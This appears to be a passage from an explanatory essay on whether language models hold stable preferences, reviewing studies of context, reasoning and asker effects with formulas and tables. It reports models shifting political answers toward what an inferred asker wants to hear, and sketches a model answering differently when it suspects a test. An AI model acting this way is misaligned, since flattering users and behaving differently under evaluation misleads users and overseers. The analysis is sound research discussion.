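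With thousands of prompts per comparison, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so these counts do not show how large the differences were. Changing the wording moved a country by an average of 0.36 places in the ranking, and changing the context moved it by about one place out of 15. Some of the movement had a consistent direction. On the four subjective traits, the gap in average rank between Global North and Global South countries varied by 1.9 places across contexts. All five models leaned further towards the South in the vlog, and further towards the North in the neutral context, than they did on average.

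The small effect of temperature is weaker evidence of a stable preference than it seems. When the answer is a single token, temperature changes how often the less likely option appears but never which option is more likely. A ranking based on many repeated trials can therefore stay the same while individual answers become much noisier.

Trhlik and colleagues then tested a stronger claim. They describe earlier work by Mazeika and colleagues, who argued that models develop coherent systems of values, with stable rates at which they would trade one outcome for another. To estimate such rates, a researcher gives each outcome a utility μ and a noise level σ, and fits them to the model's choices so that

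P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The ratio μA/μB is the exchange rate. Trhlik and colleagues used 50 outcomes, such as receiving a million dollars, saving 100 dogs or stopping the AI's own shutdown.

The order of the outcomes hardly depended on context, with an average correlation of 0.96. The exchange rates were less stable, and for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of this gap would appear even if context had no effect, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest. A few reversals are still striking. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog and for none in the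 other three contexts.

### Why reliable answers in one context are not enough

Suppose a model answers "permissible" in 95% of runs when the promise question appears in a Reddit post, and in 5% of runs when it appears in a school essay. Within each context, two runs agree 90.5% of the time. A researcher who used only the Reddit version could run it a thousand times, reword it, and report a strong, stable preference. Another researcher could do the same with the essay version and report the opposite.

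If the two contexts are equally common, the variance of a single answer divides into

0.25 = 0.0475 + 0.2025

where the first term on the right is the variance within contexts and the second is the variance between them. Context then accounts for 81% of the variation, and a study in one context misses all of it. More runs only give a more precise estimate for that context.

A bare question is also a context, so leaving the context out doesn't solve the problem. In the country test, models hedged more in the neutral context than in any other, and their rankings there were often further from the average. Turning reasoning on or off also changes the context in this sense. A model could answer reliably in both modes and still give different answers, and there would be no particular reason to treat either one as its real preference.

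In one test by Trhlik and colleagues, reasoning increased the influence of context. They repeated the utility test on Qwen3-30B with almost no room to write before the choice. Without reasoning, 18.8% of the rank comparisons differed significantly between contexts, compared with 29.4% with reasoning. The typical spread in Qwen's exchange rates was 1.36-fold without reasoning and 2.33-fold with it. The paper instead compares the 1.36 with 2.47, the average for all five models.

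This result comes from one model and one task, and the reasoning was unusual. A model that writes a vlog script before choosing has more vlog text to respond to when it chooses. It is also unclear whose preference the choice expresses, since a vlog script is written in the voice of the person who will read it aloud. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a shift in the model's preferences from a shift in its guess about what the user expects.

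Context also affected how the models organised their reasoning. When they wrote news articles, the first word announcing a winner came a little past the middle of the text on average, while in the neutral and vlog contexts it came in the final third. News articles usually put the conclusion early, so an early verdict may reflect the genre rather than an early decision.

### Short answers and long arguments

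Models may also express different values when they write more. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (Nair and Wang, 2025) compared the values in short and long answers from five model families with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The short answers were choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether Emma should publicly disclose her health status. Each action came with a list of values, such as honesty and courage for disclosing it, and privacy and independence for keeping it private. To estimate how strongly a model preferred each of 301 values, the study used an algorithm for rating players in team games and treated every choice as a win for one team of values over another.

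For the long answers, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments and put those for its preferred values first. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it appeared on average. The two sets of scores were only weakly correlated. Training the models to follow instructions and human preferences improved the match somewhat. The long-answer scores also varied with the number of arguments, and those from 5-argument answers differed most from the rest.

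A weak correlation between two measures doesn't necessarily mean that they measure different preferences, because noise also lowers it. In the standard formula,

r(observed) = r(true) · √(R1 · R2)

where R1 and R2 are the reliabilities of the two measures. If both are 0.5, two measures of exactly the same preference will correlate at only 0.5. Nair and Wang provide a partial check, because they also sampled ten long responses at temperature 0.9 and compared the value scores from each pair. OLMo-7B gave inconsistent scores even across these repeats, so noise could explain much of the poor match between its short and long answers. Noise of this kind is a less convincing explanation for models that repeated themselves more consistently.

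The two methods may also measure different things. A choice to disclose counts in favour of honesty, courage and love, though perhaps only one of them influenced the choice. The order of the arguments shows what the model puts first when asked to rank its reasons, which may depend as much on how essays usually begin as on what would decide a choice.

These long arguments are part of the answer, so the study does not test the effect of reasoning before an answer. The model wrote them for a reader and made no later choice that they could influence. In the country test, the argument was also part of the written output, but it came before the choice and could affect it. A reasoning trace also comes before the answer, but it is usually separate from the text meant for the user. A model might therefore favour privacy in a long essay and honesty in a quick choice without its reasoning having changed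 any preference. To study the effect of reasoning, a researcher has to keep the form of the final answer fixed and vary only what comes before it.

### A guess about who is asking

A prompt also contains clues about the person who wrote it. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether these clues affect political answers. They gave six models 500 questions from Pew Research surveys on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. In some conditions, one sentence identified the person asking, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The researchers then checked whether each answer was closer to the survey responses of Democrats or Republicans. On 30 of the questions, they also asked the model beforehand which answer the person wanted to hear:

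| Person asking | Answers closer to Democrats (range across models) | Model expects the person to want the Democratic answer (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 70–77% | 75% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

Random variation between runs can't explain the large shift when the asker was introduced as conservative. The total number of responses implies that each model answered each question about once per condition, so a single changed answer is weak evidence, but chance changes would largely cancel out over 500 questions. Introducing the asker as an academic who studies language models changed the shares by no more than five percentage points.

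Törnberg and Schimmel report that the models moved 8.0 times as far for the conservative asker as for the progressive one, measured by the distance between distributions of answers. Judged by the shares in the table, the shift was only about three times as large. One explanation is that the models already assumed a left-leaning asker when the prompt did not mention one, so the progressive label added little. In a separate open-ended test, 94% of responses described the likely asker as a researcher, pollster or academic.

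Another explanation is that the models have left-leaning preferences of their own and little room to move further left. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against a fixed ideology because the models that started furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80). With six models, this correlation narrowly misses significance at the 5% level. The shift is also calculated from the starting position, so errors in measuring that position would by themselves produce some correlation.

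The models' reports of what the asker wants are also ambiguous. A model that prefers the Democratic answer might assume the asker does too. Törnberg and Schimmel caution that such reports may not describe the computation behind the answer. The models may also have read "As a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to play that role. But the pattern also appeared, more weakly, when the asker claimed to work for a conservative or progressive think tank, which is harder to read as an instruction to play a role.

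A reasoning trace could reflect a guess about what the user wants to hear without mentioning it. In the résumé experiment, the candidate's name affected which true statements the model wrote, and such a guess could have the same effect.

Reasoning could also change the answer by changing the guess. If u stands for the kind of person the model takes the asker to be, then

P(a | q) = Σ(u) P(u | q) · P(a | q, u)

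Suppose the model answers "permissible" 90% of the time to someone who seems to want permission and 30% of the time to someone who seems to be testing it. With reasoning off, it treats the two as equally likely, so it answers "permissible" 60% of the time. With reasoning on, it notes in its trace that the question resembles a textbook example and raises its estimate of the probability of a test to 90%. It then answers "permissible" only 36% of the time. Its stance has moved by 24 points, but its answer rates for each kind of person have not changed.

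There is slight evidence that reasoning models are more sensitive to who is asking. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5, which the researchers class as reasoning models, shifted their answers the most for the conservative asker, with only 14% to 15% staying closer to Democrats. But these models differ from the others in many ways, and the researchers did not vary the amount of reasoning within a model.

### Giving one model's reasoning to another

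If an answer depends on a stored preference, two models with different preferences might read the same reasoning and still disagree. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested a version of this on seven open reasoning models, using questions from ChaosNLI. For each item in this dataset, 100 people gave a judgment, and they often disagreed considerably. In two parts, MNLI and SNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the third, αNLI, they chose the better of two explanations.

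The method has four steps:

1. Each model reasons about every question, and the researchers save the trace.
2. Every model receives the traces of all the models, including its own.
3. The researchers read the probability that the receiving model gives to each answer.
4. They calculate how much of the variation in the results depends on which model wrote the trace, and how much on which model read it.

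They compared the answers with the human judgments in three ways. The table gives the share of variation due to the trace, followed by the share due to the model that read it:

| Questions | Top answer matches the most common human label | Distance from the human distribution | Ranking of the options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 99.5% / 0.1% | 8.7% / 83.3% | 13.1% / 71.1% |
| SNLI | 98.6% / 0.2% | 22.2% / 67.7% | 3.3% / 81.7% |
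| αNLI | 99.4% / 0.1% | 15.2% / 76.9% | 99.4% / 0.1% |

The trace almost completely determined accuracy, while the model reading it mostly determined how probability was spread over the options. According to the paper's abstract, the models' priors (the tendencies they bring to the question) account for over 80% of the ranking of options, but on MNLI the figure is 71.1%. With only two options, as in αNLI, the top answer determines the whole ranking.

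The percentages are shares of the variation between models, which was sometimes small. With their own traces, the seven models matched the most common human label on 75.0% to 77.8% of SNLI items, so the trace explains nearly all of a range of about three points.

Much of the trace's influence also came from its final part. On MNLI, the first six tenths of the trace accounted for 8.5% of the variation in accuracy, the first nine tenths for 65.2%, and the full trace for 99.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the final part usually states a conclusion, which the reading model follows. This resembles Garcia's finding that models often copy the last answer line. On αNLI the rise was more gradual, and the first half of the trace already accounted for 41.7%, so copying the conclusion can't fully explain the trace's influence there.

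The 99% result is also more compatible with a stored preference than it first appears. A model with a lasting preference for keeping promises could express it by writing about trust in its reasoning. If another model then read that trace and answered "impermissible", the analysis would attribute the answer to the trace, even though the first model's preference had produced the trace. The experiment measures the effect of reasoning that has already been written, but a stored preference may act mainly by influencing what reasoning the model writes.

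Conversely, the large share for the reading model does not necessarily reflect its opinions. After reading the same conclusion, one model might give it a probability of 0.99 and another 0.80 because the first concentrates probability more sharply. The questions were about the meaning of sentences, so we don't know whether the same division would hold for moral or political judgments.

### Three accounts of a changed answer

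One account is that the model has a stable disposition, and context pushes its answers one way or the other. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) provide some of the better evidence for this in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. Each option stood for one of ten basic values in a theory by the psychologist Schwartz, such as security, benevolence or power. Ten models from American and Chinese companies chose the values in almost the same proportions, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between each pair of models. Across five wordings of the prompt, the frequency of each value varied by only about 2.5% of its average. Results at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1.0 did not differ significantly.

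This stability is in the totals, where opposite changes in individual answers can cancel out. Some of the agreement may also come from the options themselves. In one question, a separated parent is upset that the other parent plans to introduce their son to a new partner. One option is to propose a meeting to clarify their agreement, and another is to "use your position as a parent" to insist on being consulted. A model could choose the first because it is better advice, regardless of the model's values.

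The study also gives reasons to doubt that a single disposition lies behind the answers. When Huang and colleagues gave the models a questionnaire about their values, the results correlated only 0.32 with the values the models chose in the scenarios. The correlation for people was not much higher, at 0.41, so a weak match does not by itself show that there is no underlying preference. The models' choices also formed two groups, one for relationships and ethics and the other for work, money and education.

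A second account is that the model has several dispositions, each bound to a kind of context. The country experiment fits this well, because the shifts were systematic and several had the same direction in all five models. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that different contexts draw on different values that the models acquired from their training text. We can write the difference between these two accounts as

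log(p / (1 − p)) = s(q) + b(c) + i(q, c)

where p is the probability of "permissible", s(q) is the model's general leaning on question q, b(c) is the push that context c gives to every question, and i(q, c) is an effect specific to that question in that context. If s(q) dominates, there is one disposition that context modulates. If i(q, c) dominates, the model has something closer to a separate disposition for each context. The boundary is a matter of degree.

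On a third account, the model constructs its answer on the spot from whatever considerations come up. Its answers may still be consistent, because the same weights may produce similar considerations each time. But the model would have no stored verdict about promises for the reasoning to reveal or overturn. A borrowed reasoning trace can change the final choice, which fits this account, although simple copying would produce the same result.

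The accounts lead to different expectations about longer reasoning:

| Account | Answers in different contexts | Repeated runs in one context |
|---|---|---|
| One disposition, modulated by context | Move closer together, if the reasoning discounts irrelevant features of the context | Increasingly give the same verdict |
| Several dispositions, each bound to a context | Stay apart or move further apart | Increasingly give the verdict typical of that context |
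| Answers constructed on the spot | Depend on the considerations raised, so the same trace leads to similar verdicts in different contexts | Can end in firm but opposite verdicts |

The condition in the first row matters because reasoning may also focus on the context and increase its effect, as it may have done for Qwen. A failure to converge would therefore be evidence against the first account, but would not refute it.

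I think the evidence supports a stored preference more strongly for some questions than for others. Models ranked very different outcomes, such as nuclear war and a small sum of money, in much the same way across contexts. Didenko and colleagues likewise found that switching reasoning on left most value choices unchanged. Close comparisons depended much more on context, and the promise question is probably one of these, since it sets a modest sum of money against a friend's plans.

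If reasoning changes the model's answer to that question from "permissible" to "impermissible", all three accounts can explain the change without any change in a stored preference. Reasoning may have altered how strongly the context affected a stable disposition, activated a different disposition, or raised considerations that led to a new answer. If the user asks again with reasoning off, the model will probably go back to answering "permissible".
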